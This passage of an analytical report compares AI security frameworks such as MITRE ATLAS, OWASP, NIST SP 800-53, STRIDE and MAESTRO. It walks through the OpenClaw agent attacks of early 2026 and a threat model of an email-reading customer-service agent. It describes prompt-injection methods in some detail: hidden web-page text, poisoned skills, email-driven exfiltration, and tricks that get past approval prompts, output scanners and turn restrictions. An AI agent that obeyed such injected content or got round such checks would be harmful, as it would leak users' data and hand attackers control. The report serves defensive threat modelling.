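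| Expert interviews and workshops, as by Gekker and colleagues | What informed people think the field should do first | Whether they are right |

Ogbanufe and Agrawal's matching of ATLAS cases to OWASP categories resembles the third design, while the Cloud Security Alliance's gap tables compare documents only with each other. None of these studies compares organisations that use a framework with similar organisations that don't, so none is evidence that attacker taxonomies or control catalogues lead to fewer or smaller incidents. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether assessments find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

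The closest thing to outcome evidence is a trial that Foundjem and colleagues ran with 16 analysts in a security operations centre. Their software scores the severity of a threat by linking known flaws to attack techniques, affected products and similar attacks. Over two weeks it sorted alerts on 412 incidents into three queues by severity. The average time before an analyst first acted fell from 37 minutes to 28, with no significant change in false alarms. Faster response could well reduce damage, but the trial did not measure damage. It also tested only one scoring tool, so it provides little evidence about teams that simply read ATLAS.

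They also tested two defences in an invented scenario, in which a former contractor attacks a text classifier through its public interface. After about 600 queries, the attacker had cut a standard measure of the classifier's accuracy by 27%. Limiting the rate of queries and hiding the classifier's exact confidence reduced that drop to 4%. This is evidence that these controls work against this attack, which a coverage percentage can't show, though a real attacker might switch to another method.

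Huwyler proposes to fill the gap by simulating a company's likely losses. The company would estimate how often each threat occurs, what it costs, and how much each control reduces either or both. This helps a finance director compare a new input filter with an insurance policy. But the figures for the reductions come from past data and expert judgement, and AI security lacks past data. The simulation can calculate losses on the assumption that a filter halves the number of leaks, but it can't test that assumption.

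It would be difficult to study whether adopting a framework reduces security incidents. Organisations that follow SP 800-53 keep better logs and so discover more incidents, which could make them appear less secure than organisations that never check. Large companies are more likely both to adopt frameworks and to attract attackers. Serious incidents are rare enough that a comparison of a few dozen companies might miss a real difference.

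Researchers could avoid some of these problems by running the attacks themselves. They could send the same set of poisoned emails to a group of similar companies before and after each adopts a control, with the companies adopting it in random order, and count how many emails succeed and how many records leak. The furniture shop can run a smaller version on its own by sending the same hundred test emails before and after it limits the chatbot to one customer's record. It would learn more about its own safety from this test than from any of the percentages above.

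## The OpenClaw incidents

Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, security researchers attacked the AI agent OpenClaw in four different ways. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer and acts through the user's accounts. MITRE mapped the attacks to ATLAS and published its findings on 9 February. Criminals were attacking OpenClaw's users during the same weeks.

### What OpenClaw can do

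OpenClaw takes requests through ordinary chat apps and can read web pages, run commands and send messages. According to *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. It became very popular in late January, changed names twice within four days (from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw), and had more than 145,000 GitHub stars by early February.

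Beardslee blames four design choices for the danger: full access to the computer's command line, passwords and keys stored in plain text, memory that lasts between conversations, and add-ons that nobody vets. Command-line access and lasting memory are also much of the appeal. The add-ons, called *skills*, are sets of files that teach the agent a task, and people share them through a public registry, ClawHub.

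### The four demonstrations

On 25 January, researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Some had no login, and a configuration mistake let O'Reilly past the login on others. The panels displayed keys for services such as Slack and Telegram. O'Reilly could also send requests to the agent, which in at least one case ran commands with full administrator rights inside its container (the closed environment meant to hold it).

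A day later, O'Reilly published a skill with a hidden instruction to contact O'Reilly's server. The skill did no harm and warned users about the danger. MITRE's report mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the ATLAS case study explains that O'Reilly had inflated the count with a script to make the skill look popular. The case study records 16 people who ran the skill in the first eight hours. In its account, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, ran the skill and asked for approval before contacting the server, but the address resembled the registry's and the user agreed.

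The third demonstration came from the security company DepthFirst. OpenClaw's control panel accepted a server address from a web link without checking it, then sent that server the token that gives access to the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that restricting OpenClaw to connections from its own computer didn't prevent this, because the victim's browser made the connection. One click on such a link could therefore let an attacker turn off the agent's requests for approval, escape its container and run commands on the host computer.

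The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fix to 30 January. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appeared two days later, when anyone who had updated at once was already protected against the flaw.

On 3 February, the AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack that used text hidden in a web page. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, the text made the agent run a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw reads along with its standing instructions. From then on, the agent fetched commands from the researchers' server whenever its user said hello.

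MITRE describes the four cases as "critical incidents" in its report, but labels all of them Exercise in ATLAS.

### What criminals did

Security companies have given the most detail about a criminal campaign that used malicious skills, the simplest of these methods. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that attackers uploaded more than 230 of them between 27 and 29 January. The attackers disguised many as cryptocurrency trading tools and used them to steal wallets and browser data. Conscia, an IT company, puts the number at 341, or 12% of the registry, and says later scans found more than 800. Most of the 341 installed an existing program that steals data from Macs.

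Thieves also got OpenClaw's keys and tokens without attacking OpenClaw itself. According to a second summary from Aviatrix, the security firm Hudson Rock found that ordinary data-stealing malware was taking the configuration files that held them, along with other data.

It is less clear how much criminals used the one-click flaw. KELA's *OpenClaw or OpenFlaw?* says that discussions among criminals revealed active exploitation. KELA sells threat intelligence, so it has some interest in alarming people, but its claim doesn't contradict ATLAS, whose Exercise label applies only to DepthFirst's demonstration and not to what others did with the flaw afterwards.

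### How MITRE looked for chokepoints

MITRE added the four cases to ATLAS on 6 February, three days after the last demonstration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the attack flow, and used it to deduce the "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on.

An *attack flow* is a diagram that shows an attack as a sequence of actions, conditions and decision points. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) argues that a list of techniques doesn't show what made each step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends drawing flows after an incident to find out which defences failed and which worked.

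O'Reilly's first case shows why the connections between steps matter. Getting into the control panel gave separate access to the stored keys and to the agent. The ATLAS entry instead lists the ten steps as a single sequence, in which reading the keys leads to talking to the agent. A defender who trusted that sequence might expect locking the chat window to protect the keys, which were visible without using the chat. An attack flow can show the two branches. Oeltjenbruns has since drawn the HiddenLayer case as an attack flow in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*.

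MITRE's report lists direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, and changes to an agent's configuration as common techniques. The table shows how often each appears in the case studies in MITRE's July 2026 data file.

| Case | Steps | Prompt injection | Tool invocation | Changed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open control panels | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned skill | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
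| One-click flaw | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| HiddenLayer's web page | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

O'Reilly carried out the "prompt injection" in the first row by typing into the chat window. ATLAS classifies it as indirect, although its description says that O'Reilly prompted the agent directly.

The one-click flaw differs from the other incidents because the attacker's script sent commands directly to the software around the model, without having to manipulate the model itself. A perfect defence against prompt injection would have blocked the HiddenLayer attack but not this one.

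A common technique is also not necessarily a chokepoint, meaning a step that an attacker can't easily avoid. It may be common because researchers like to demonstrate it. Four demonstrations, two of them by the same person, are thin evidence for the "likeliest" in Sundar's title. MITRE also uses each technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, which the maturity label doesn't measure. The three techniques are still sensible places to start, since an agent that can't misuse its tools is far less useful to an attacker.

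### The recommended mitigations

For prompt injection, MITRE recommends guardrails and restrictions on tools, as ATLAS does for attacks like the Copilot email. It recommends tighter permissions against credential theft, and human approval before an agent sends data out or deletes it. For poisoned memory, its advice includes logging, separating the agent's components and "memory hardening", which limits what an agent may save. Memory hardening addresses a weakness in OpenClaw, which stored text from web pages, skills and its user in the same way, with no record of which to trust.

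MITRE's table gave no mitigation for malicious links, escape from the container, or changes to the agent's configuration, and marked all three "Still Under Investigation". All three appear in the one-click attack, and MITRE had named configuration changes as one of the most common techniques.

The July file improves on this only slightly. It lists 12 mitigations for tool invocation, but none for container escape and none directly for malicious links. It lists one for configuration changes, which is to test the system with simulated attacks. The description of that mitigation suggests using the results to improve access controls, change approval, integrity monitoring and restoration from trusted copies, all of which already have controls in SP 800-53.

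### One attack, read twice

Suppose a clerk at the furniture shop installs OpenClaw on the office computer and asks it to summarise HiddenLayer's page. The first two columns below condense the 18 steps in ATLAS. The last two are this report's analysis, not MITRE's, and assume that the shop applies each control properly, which no mapping can guarantee. Codes beginning with AIS are from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AIS-15 follows the numbering in version 1.0.3), and the others are from SP 800-53.

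| What happens | ATLAS technique | What an assessor would ask about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies OpenClaw's public code | Discover LLM System Information | Nothing, since anyone can read the code | No good control |
| The attacker sets up a web page with an address like OpenClaw's own | Acquire Infrastructure; Stage Capabilities | Nothing on the shop's side | No good control |
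| The clerk mistakes the page for a real one and has the agent read it | Masquerading; Drive-by Compromise | SC-7, Boundary Protection: which sites can the agent reach? | An ordinary control stops it, if the shop allows only approved sites |
| The model takes the page's text for a request from the clerk | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; LLM Jailbreak | AIS-09, on filtering input; AIS-15, on telling prompts apart | Needs an AI-specific control, and a filter may miss it |
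| The agent runs a script | AI Agent Tool Invocation | AC-6, Least Privilege, and CM-7, Least Functionality: why can it run scripts? | An ordinary control stops it, if the agent can do its job without the command line; otherwise AIS-11, on agent boundaries |
| The script alters a file of standing instructions | Modify AI Agent Configuration | CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change: who can edit the file? | An ordinary control stops it |
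| The new instructions affect every conversation | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | SI-7, on software and information integrity: would anyone notice the change? | No good control at this step, beyond restoring the file |
| The agent collects orders from the attacker and carries them out | Command and control through an AI agent (AML.T0108) | SC-7 again, and SI-4, System Monitoring | An ordinary control stops it, if the shop allows only approved sites |

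Ordinary controls could stop four of the eight steps, even though the attack depends on fooling a language model. How well they work depends on the conditions in the last column. CM-5 works only if the agent has its own account. If OpenClaw runs under the clerk's account, so does the script, which can then edit anything the clerk can. A list of approved sites suits a shop that uses the agent for invoices, but someone who wants a general assistant to read the web would probably soon turn the list off.

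AI makes the real difference in the fourth row. HiddenLayer's text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate its user's messages from material it has fetched. An ordinary input check would pass the page because it is valid text. Training staff doesn't help much either, since the clerk only asked for a summary.

### What the attack sequence adds

The sequences show which safeguards would work against several attacks. If OpenClaw could not run commands, the HiddenLayer attack, the poisoned skill and the one-click takeover would all fail before their most damaging steps. O'Reilly would still have found the keys in the control panels, but would not have got administrator rights. Few of OpenClaw's fans would accept this restriction, because it would remove much of the reason for installing OpenClaw.

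An easier safeguard is to keep the security settings and standing instructions where neither the agent nor its control interface can change them. This would interrupt both the one-click attack, which went through the software, and HiddenLayer's attack, which went through the model. The Snowflake agent had a similar weakness, since it could switch off its own sandbox.

The sequences also show how a control can be present and still fail. An assessor with a checklist could have recorded that Claude Code and OpenClaw both ask for approval before running risky commands. But in the poisoned skill case, the user approved the command because the address looked right, and in the one-click case, the attacker's script turned the approval prompt off. It would be more useful for the assessor to ask who or what can turn the prompt off.

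### What the control list adds

The control list includes CM-8, System Component Inventory, which requires an organisation to keep a list of what it has installed. The shop's manager may not know that the clerk has OpenClaw, in which case nobody will update it, limit its permissions or watch its traffic. Every ATLAS sequence begins with the agent already in place, so a defender who reads only the attacks could miss the need for an inventory.

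OpenClaw can also end up on a computer without anyone choosing it. Aviatrix reports that a flaw in Cline CLI, another software tool, caused OpenClaw to be installed unintentionally on about 4,000 developers' systems. CM-11, User-Installed Software, wouldn't catch all of these installations, because it concerns what users install themselves, but a regular search of the shop's computers for new software would.

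IA-5, Authenticator Management, covers the protection of passwords and keys. HiddenLayer's attack never touched the stored keys, so a defender who studied only that attack would have no reason to consider them. The malware that Hudson Rock found stole the files containing them, without any prompt injection.

Installing updates promptly (SI-2, Flaw Remediation) would have closed the one-click flaw, but it is not enough for software that changes this quickly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), published on 17 February, 18 days after the first fix, describes another flaw in how OpenClaw handled the same kind of server address. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could send its credentials to a local address supplied by the model.

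According to the July advisory, OpenClaw also normally treats installed plugins as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval rule, so a malicious add-on that a user chose to install may not count as a flaw in OpenClaw. A vulnerability scanner could then find nothing wrong on the clerk's computer while a fake trading tool emptied the shop's accounts. The shop would need a rule about which skills staff may install, and someone to read each skill's files before anyone uses it.

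## A threat model of one customer-service agent, using both kinds of list

A threat model starts with one system and the people who will run it, whereas MITRE's analysts started with the OpenClaw attacks and worked backwards to possible defences. This example uses the agent in ATLAS case study AML.CS0037, which Zenity's researchers built and attacked in June 2025. According to MITRE, they modelled it on a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. Zenity's agent passes each customer's emailed request, with the customer's history, to the right consultant.

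Suppose a consulting firm runs the same kind of agent today. The firm, its ratings and its test results are invented, but the attack steps and the links between techniques and mitigations come from version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file.

### Drawing the data flows

The developers begin with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists four kinds of element in such diagrams: outside people and systems, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The developers then mark the *trust boundaries*, where data passes between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees. For a small system, a table can replace the diagram.

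| Flow | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone to the inbox | Email from customers and strangers | Yes, into the firm |
| Inbox to agent | The same text, which the model reads alongside its instructions | Yes, from data to something the model may obey |
| Account-owner file to agent | Which consultant looks after which customer | No |
| Customer database to agent | Records of past work | No |
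| Agent to consultant | The request and its background | No |
| Agent to any other address | Whatever the agent writes | Yes, out of the firm |

The last flow isn't part of the design, because the agent only needs to email consultants. But its email tool could write to anyone, and Zenity's researchers relied on this throughout the attack. Developers should therefore draw the flows the permissions allow as well as the ones they intended, and the tool's settings are a better guide to what is allowed than the design document.

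The flow from inbox to agent is the hardest to protect. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) suggests tagging some lines in the diagram as "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", presumably because a model may respect such a line in one conversation and not in the next. The tag is a useful reminder not to rely on that line alone.

### Finding threats with three lists

STRIDE, a checklist that began at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access one shouldn't have). The developers consider which of the six could happen at each flow. They then look for matching entries in ATLAS and in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The OWASP entries in the table have the same names in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

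| STRIDE | Threat to this agent | Closest ATLAS technique | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes as if he were a customer | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None |
| Tampering | Text in an email changes the agent's task | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Prompt Injection |
| Repudiation | Nobody can tell which email made the agent open which records | None | None |
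| Information disclosure | The agent emails customer data to an outsider | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails runs up the computing bill | Cost Harvesting | Unbounded Consumption |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider reads the database through the agent | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Excessive Agency |

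Of the three, only STRIDE directly reveals that there is no record of who caused what. The firm would want one after a theft, when it has to notify the customers whose data was stolen.

ATLAS adds the order of events. MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps, and the first 11 come before the agent collects any customer data. The researchers looked for support addresses on the target's website, sent an email to find out whether an agent was reading the inbox, and got a reply at an address of their choosing. They then used more emails to learn what the agent could read and which tools it had. The first suspicious reply went out ten steps before the stolen records left the firm, so a security team that noticed it would have had a good chance of stopping the rest of the attack.

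OWASP's list adds failures that need no attacker, such as an agent that sends a request to the wrong consultant. Its entry on improper output handling also points to a risk for the people who read what the agent writes. In another ATLAS case, researchers got Lenovo's customer-service chatbot to produce a reply containing code that ran in a support worker's browser and took the cookie that kept the worker logged in. The consulting firm's agent writes to consultants, so they are possible targets too.

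### Ranking by maturity and impact

The firm can't work on everything at once, so it ranks the techniques by the evidence behind them (the ATLAS maturity label) and by the harm they would do.

The maturity labels don't separate the techniques much. Of the eight that deal most directly with the agent, MITRE labels seven Demonstrated and one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, Realized. A team in a hurry can also misread the labels, because LLM Prompt Injection is Realized as a parent technique, but its indirect and triggered forms, which threaten this agent, are only Demonstrated. The direct form, in which the attacker is a user of the model, is also Realized.

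The ranking therefore depends mostly on impact. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) rates impact from 0 (negligible, local and easily reversed) to 3 (severe, such as a long outage or a general loss of trust), and the system's owner provides or confirms the ratings. The firm might give 3 to the theft of customer records, 2 to the collection of records inside the agent, 2 to prompt injection, and 1 to an outsider learning which tools the agent has.

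Each technique is rated separately here, but an attacker has to combine them. Learning the agent's tools does little harm by itself, but Zenity's researchers needed that knowledge to write the prompt that stole the data. So the firm should also look for steps that the attacker can't easily avoid. In this attack, both the early discoveries and the final theft depended on the agent's ability to email outsiders.

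### Choosing the controls

MITRE links at least one mitigation to nine of the attack's 12 distinct techniques. The exceptions are writing the malicious prompt, getting it into the inbox, and finding out which data sources the agent can use. Some of those mitigations wouldn't help this firm.

For two techniques, discovering the agent's tools and discovering what triggers it, the only linked mitigation is to keep such details out of public documents. Zenity's researchers learned these details from the agent's replies, so the mitigation would have made no difference.

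Exfiltration through the agent's tools has eight mitigations, but several assume a different kind of agent. One has the agent inherit its user's permissions, but this agent starts work when an email arrives, with no user present. Another restricts automatic use of tools when untrusted data is present. Every job here begins with an email that might come from anyone, so a strict version of this rule would stop the agent from ever using its tools automatically. Asking a person to confirm each use of a tool would work better, but someone would then have to read the emails, which the agent was meant to make unnecessary.

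The firm therefore uses the mitigations as ideas and turns to the catalogues for eight controls that it can assign and check. Those with two-letter codes are from NIST SP 800-53, AIS-09 is from the AI Controls Matrix, and the human approval control is from AISVS.

| Control | Setting for this agent |
|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | It can read data only about the customer whose request it is handling |
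| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Its email tool refuses every address outside the firm and reports the attempt |
| SI-4, System Monitoring | Staff get an alert if it reads data about several customers for one email |
| AIS-09, on filtering input | A filter looks for instructions in incoming email |
| Human approval | A person approves any email that covers more than one customer |
| IA-5, Authenticator Management | The keys to the customer database are out of its reach, and staff change them regularly |
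| CM-8, System Component Inventory | The firm lists the agent, its tools and the person responsible |
| CP-9, System Backup | The firm can restore the customer database |

The limit on outgoing email doesn't hamper this firm's agent, which has no reason to write to customers. The furniture shop's chatbot couldn't have the same limit, because answering customers is its whole job. A control with the same number can therefore have almost no drawback for one agent and be impossible for another, and a crosswalk can't show this difference.

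To enforce least privilege, ordinary software has to match the sender's address to a customer and pass on only that customer's data. If the model decides whose request it is handling, an attacker can try to influence that decision through the text of an email.

### Testing the controls

The red team and the firm should agree on a pass mark before testing starts. Otherwise both will be tempted to accept whatever result they get.

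Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a very similar system, a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each one three times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Two reviewers judged the 150 responses and settled disagreements by discussion. A response counted as a successful attack if the model went outside its task, revealed its standing instructions or produced forbidden content.

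They then added two defences, which stripped formatting from incoming documents and put each email between markers so that the model could tell it from instructions. The success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The rates seem to be rounded to the nearest five points, since some, such as 85% of 30 attempts, don't give a whole number of attempts, but rounding can't account for a fall this large.

Even so, 15% is a lot for an inbox that anyone can write to. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance, an attacker who sent ten emails would succeed at least once with a probability of

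1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

so ten emails would bring the attacker back to the 80% that one email had before the defences. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and ten odd emails might attract attention. But a real attacker can also rewrite the email after each failure. The filter makes the attack slower and noisier, and the firm still needs other controls behind it.

The test also scored what the model wrote, and a model can write that it has granted someone administrator rights when it has no power to do so. The consulting firm should instead count how many records the agent opened and how many of them reached an address outside the firm.

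Published attacks suggest where else to look. In three ATLAS cases, controls stopped the obvious version of an attack but failed against a slight variation.

- Google's Gemini could not use sensitive tools in the same turn of a conversation in which it read untrusted text. A researcher's email told it to wait for the next turn. The firm should therefore test whether one email can affect how the agent handles a later one.
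- Microsoft's researchers got Anthropic's coding agent to reveal a secret key by having it leave off the recognisable beginning, which hid the key from a scanner. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Any filter on the agent's output should face altered data as well as plain data.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot produced an answer with an image whose web address contained private information, and the user's program fetched the image automatically. An email to a consultant could leak data in the same way even if the agent never writes to an outsider.

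Suppose the firm's first test of the email limit fails for the last of these reasons. The developers make the agent write in plain text, without links or images, and the limit holds when the red team tries again.

### Coverage in both directions

The matrix below sets the eight techniques against the eight controls. It is an illustration, not an assessment of any real product. "Pass" means the control is relevant to the technique and worked in the test, "fail" means it is relevant but did not work, and a dash means it isn't relevant to the technique.

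| Technique | AC-6 | SC-7(10) | SI-4 | AIS-09 | Approval | IA-5 | CM-8 | CP-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | – | – | – | fail | – | – | – | – |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Activation Triggers | – | pass | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | – | pass | – | – | – | – | – | – |
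| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Embedded Knowledge | – | pass | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | fail | – | fail | – | – | – | – | – |
| Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | pass | – | pass | – | – | – | – | – |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | – | pass | – | – | fail | – | – | – |

The four failures have different causes. The filter let through more test emails than the firm's pass mark allowed. Least privilege worked for the customer database but not for the account-owner file, which the agent loads whole, as Zenity's agent did. Monitoring failed for the same file because the log recorded that the agent opened it but not how much it read. The person approving emails approved a list of customers that looked like an ordinary weekly summary.

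| Measure | On paper | Counting only controls that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques with at least one control | 7 of 8 (88%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Controls that answer at least one technique | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

A crosswalk could have produced only the middle column. The firm needed testing to find the drop from seven techniques to five, and it would probably have guessed wrongly which controls would fail. Least privilege (AC-6) failed for one data source and passed for another, so a single pass or fail mark would have been wrong.

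The percentages also don't show how much depends on one setting. The limit on outgoing email is the only working control for four of the five techniques that still have one. If a manager later wants the agent to thank customers for their requests, and a developer removes the limit to allow it, coverage falls from five techniques to one. The firm should write this beside the setting, where the developer will see it.

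One technique, getting a malicious email into the inbox, has no control. This gap is tolerable because the firm wants email from new customers and an unread email harms nobody. A team aiming for 100% coverage might buy something to fill the gap, but would probably do better to replace the account-owner file with a lookup that returns one row.

### Controls that answer no technique

Three controls in the matrix match nothing, but it would be a mistake to drop them on that evidence.

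The eight techniques come from one attack, and other attackers will work differently. A thief with a stolen database key wouldn't need to email the agent, and careful key management (IA-5) is the control that would stop him. If the firm added a ninth row for the ATLAS technique Unsecured Credentials, IA-5 would have a match, and the number of controls matched to a technique would rise from five to six out of eight without any change in the firm's security.

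Backups protect against accidents, since an agent with permission to update records could corrupt many of them through an ordinary misunderstanding. The firm needs the inventory (CM-8) because it can only write a threat model for an agent that it knows it has.

The taxonomy may also be out of date. In the data file, all eight techniques have creation dates of 30 September 2025 or later, at least three months after Zenity's demonstration. A firm that modelled the same agent in June 2025 using only ATLAS would have found none of them, and might have thought a limit on the agent's outgoing email unnecessary.

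Controls still cost money and try people's patience, so this argument doesn't justify keeping all of them. If a control counters no known attack technique, prevents no plausible accident and meets no legal or contractual duty, the firm should be able to drop it and record why.

### Residual risk, an owner and a review date

After the tests, the firm writes down the remaining risks. Each one needs a decision and a named owner, because people tend not to act on a risk assigned to the whole security team.

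| Remaining risk | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Some injected instructions still reach the model | Accept, as long as the agent can't send anything outside the firm | Head of customer service |
| The agent can read the whole account-owner file | Replace the file with a lookup within a month, then test again | Lead developer |
| A consultant replies to an impostor with real customer details | Reduce, by phoning customers on a number already on file before sending records | Head of consulting |

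The head of customer service should own the first risk because that department benefits from the agent and would have to deal with the affected customers. A developer can explain the risk but shouldn't be the one to accept it for the firm.

The firm might schedule a full review every six months, and an earlier one whenever the agent gets a new tool, data source or model. A control that passed can later fail even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry data out, but Radware's researchers bypassed this with a set of addresses prepared in advance. MITRE added that case to ATLAS on 31 July 2026. Someone at the firm should read each monthly release and check whether any new case involves an agent that reads email. This should take about an hour.

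### MAESTRO and its layers

Several groups have published their own processes, including the Cloud Security Alliance, whose MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides an agent system into seven layers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, lists the layers. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the consulting firm.

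| Layer | In the firm's agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model that may obey an email |
| 2. Data operations | The account-owner file and the customer database |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that starts the agent and connects its tools |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The cloud service that runs it |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, alerts and tests |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions and data-protection rules |
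| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, consultants and other connected systems |

The fifth layer is the most useful addition because it makes the team consider who would notice an attack, a question STRIDE covers only under repudiation.

The boundaries between MAESTRO's layers are not always clear. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) gives A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, as an example of the third layer, while *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) places protocols for communication and tool calling in the seventh. *Beyond the Mandate* has its own rules for such cases. It assigns a threat to the first layer only if the threat depends on how the model behaves, and it sorts changes to a tool's description by what changed. A team using MAESTRO should agree on similar rules at the start so that its members file the same threat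 in the same layer.

Supporters of MAESTRO often argue that STRIDE isn't enough. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing agents, says that older methods often miss risks that emerge from an agent's behaviour or cross several layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE and OWASP's lists can't be used to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. This is half right for the firm's agent. The firm easily identified the theft of customer data with STRIDE, but not the long sequence of emails before it. MAESTRO's layers don't include that sequence either, so the firm got it from ATLAS.

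The evidence for MAESTRO in these papers is mostly examples of its use, on a payment protocol, a browsing agent, a network-monitoring agent and the AAGATE platform. These examples show that the method suits many kinds of system. To show that it finds more threats than STRIDE, researchers would have to give the same system to two groups of similar skill, one using each method, and compare their lists.

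### STRIDE-AI

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep the six categories of STRIDE and give each a meaning specific to AI. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and information disclosure becomes recovering training data from a model. Denial of service becomes resource exhaustion, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. The process has six phases, from defining the scope to reporting prioritised remedies, and a free web tool guides the user through them.

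The adapted meanings of the STRIDE letters suit a company that trains models better than a firm that connects a rented model to its database. The agent's worst failure, emailing customer records to a stranger, is information disclosure in the original STRIDE. In the adapted version it falls under the bypassing of safeguards, which describes how the attack starts rather than what the firm loses. Pretending to be a customer has no obvious place in the adapted version. The firm would do better to use both meanings of each letter.

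STRIDE-AI scores risk as likelihood times impact, each from 1 to 5. In the test of the email-reading chatbot, the score fell from 4 × 5 = 20 ("Critical") to 2 × 5 = 10 ("Medium"). The likelihood scale is supposed to reflect how much skill and equipment an attack needs, but the defences didn't change either much for an attacker willing to send more emails. Lowering likelihood from 4 to 2 was therefore a judgement about the test results. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different analysts may score differently, and that testing a single sandbox chatbot can't show how the method would work elsewhere.

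### ThreMoLIA

Jedrzejewski and colleagues want a language model to do much of the drafting. The software would read design documents, diagrams and older threat models, apply STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list, and suggest mitigations from ATLAS. It would then check its own output and give it a "health score". When the developers add a component, the software would produce a new threat model for people to review.

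A tool that drafts threat models from design documents would solve a problem for the consulting firm, whose threat model will be out of date as soon as somebody connects the agent to a calendar. But the tool may also follow instructions it finds in those documents. An attacker who could edit one might be able to make the tool leave a threat out of its report, so the tool would need a threat model too.

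So far the evidence is slight. Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and asked for a threat model. It offered to cover the whole system or one component, and to follow either OWASP or ATLAS. They found this encouraging, but the paper reports no measure of whether the threats were right. Today's models are far more capable, so the trial is a poor guide to what such a tool could do now. Judging the result is harder because, as they point out, there was no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model. They planned to build one from published metrics and then compare their tool with their industrial partner's usual practice.

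### Turning evidence into ratings by rule

Huang and colleagues try to remove as much judgement as possible. An assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 by looking at specified evidence, such as a configuration file. For example, an interface with no login scores 0 for access control, and one with minimal permissions and multi-factor login scores 3. Software then calculates how strong each ATLAS mitigation is. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, while others can stand in for one another:

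strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

For each technique, the method divides the mitigations into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which add support. It then rates the technique's feasibility by fixed rules. The software checks the rows of this table from the top and uses the first one that fits.

| Feasibility | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 (easiest for the attacker) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
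| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 | All core mitigations have strength 3, and all optional ones at least 2 |

Suppose the firm treats the email tool's permissions as core for exfiltration and logging as optional. With permissions at 3 and logging at 1, feasibility is 1. If a developer lets the agent email anyone and permissions drop to 0, feasibility rises to 3, however good the logging is. This seems right, and it is a better warning than a small fall in a coverage percentage.

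Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to check the rules for 54 techniques and 32 mitigations. It found no combination of scores that left a technique without a rating, and none in which a stronger control made an attack look easier. The check shows that the rules are consistent, but not that a technique rated 3 is easier to carry out in practice than one rated 1.

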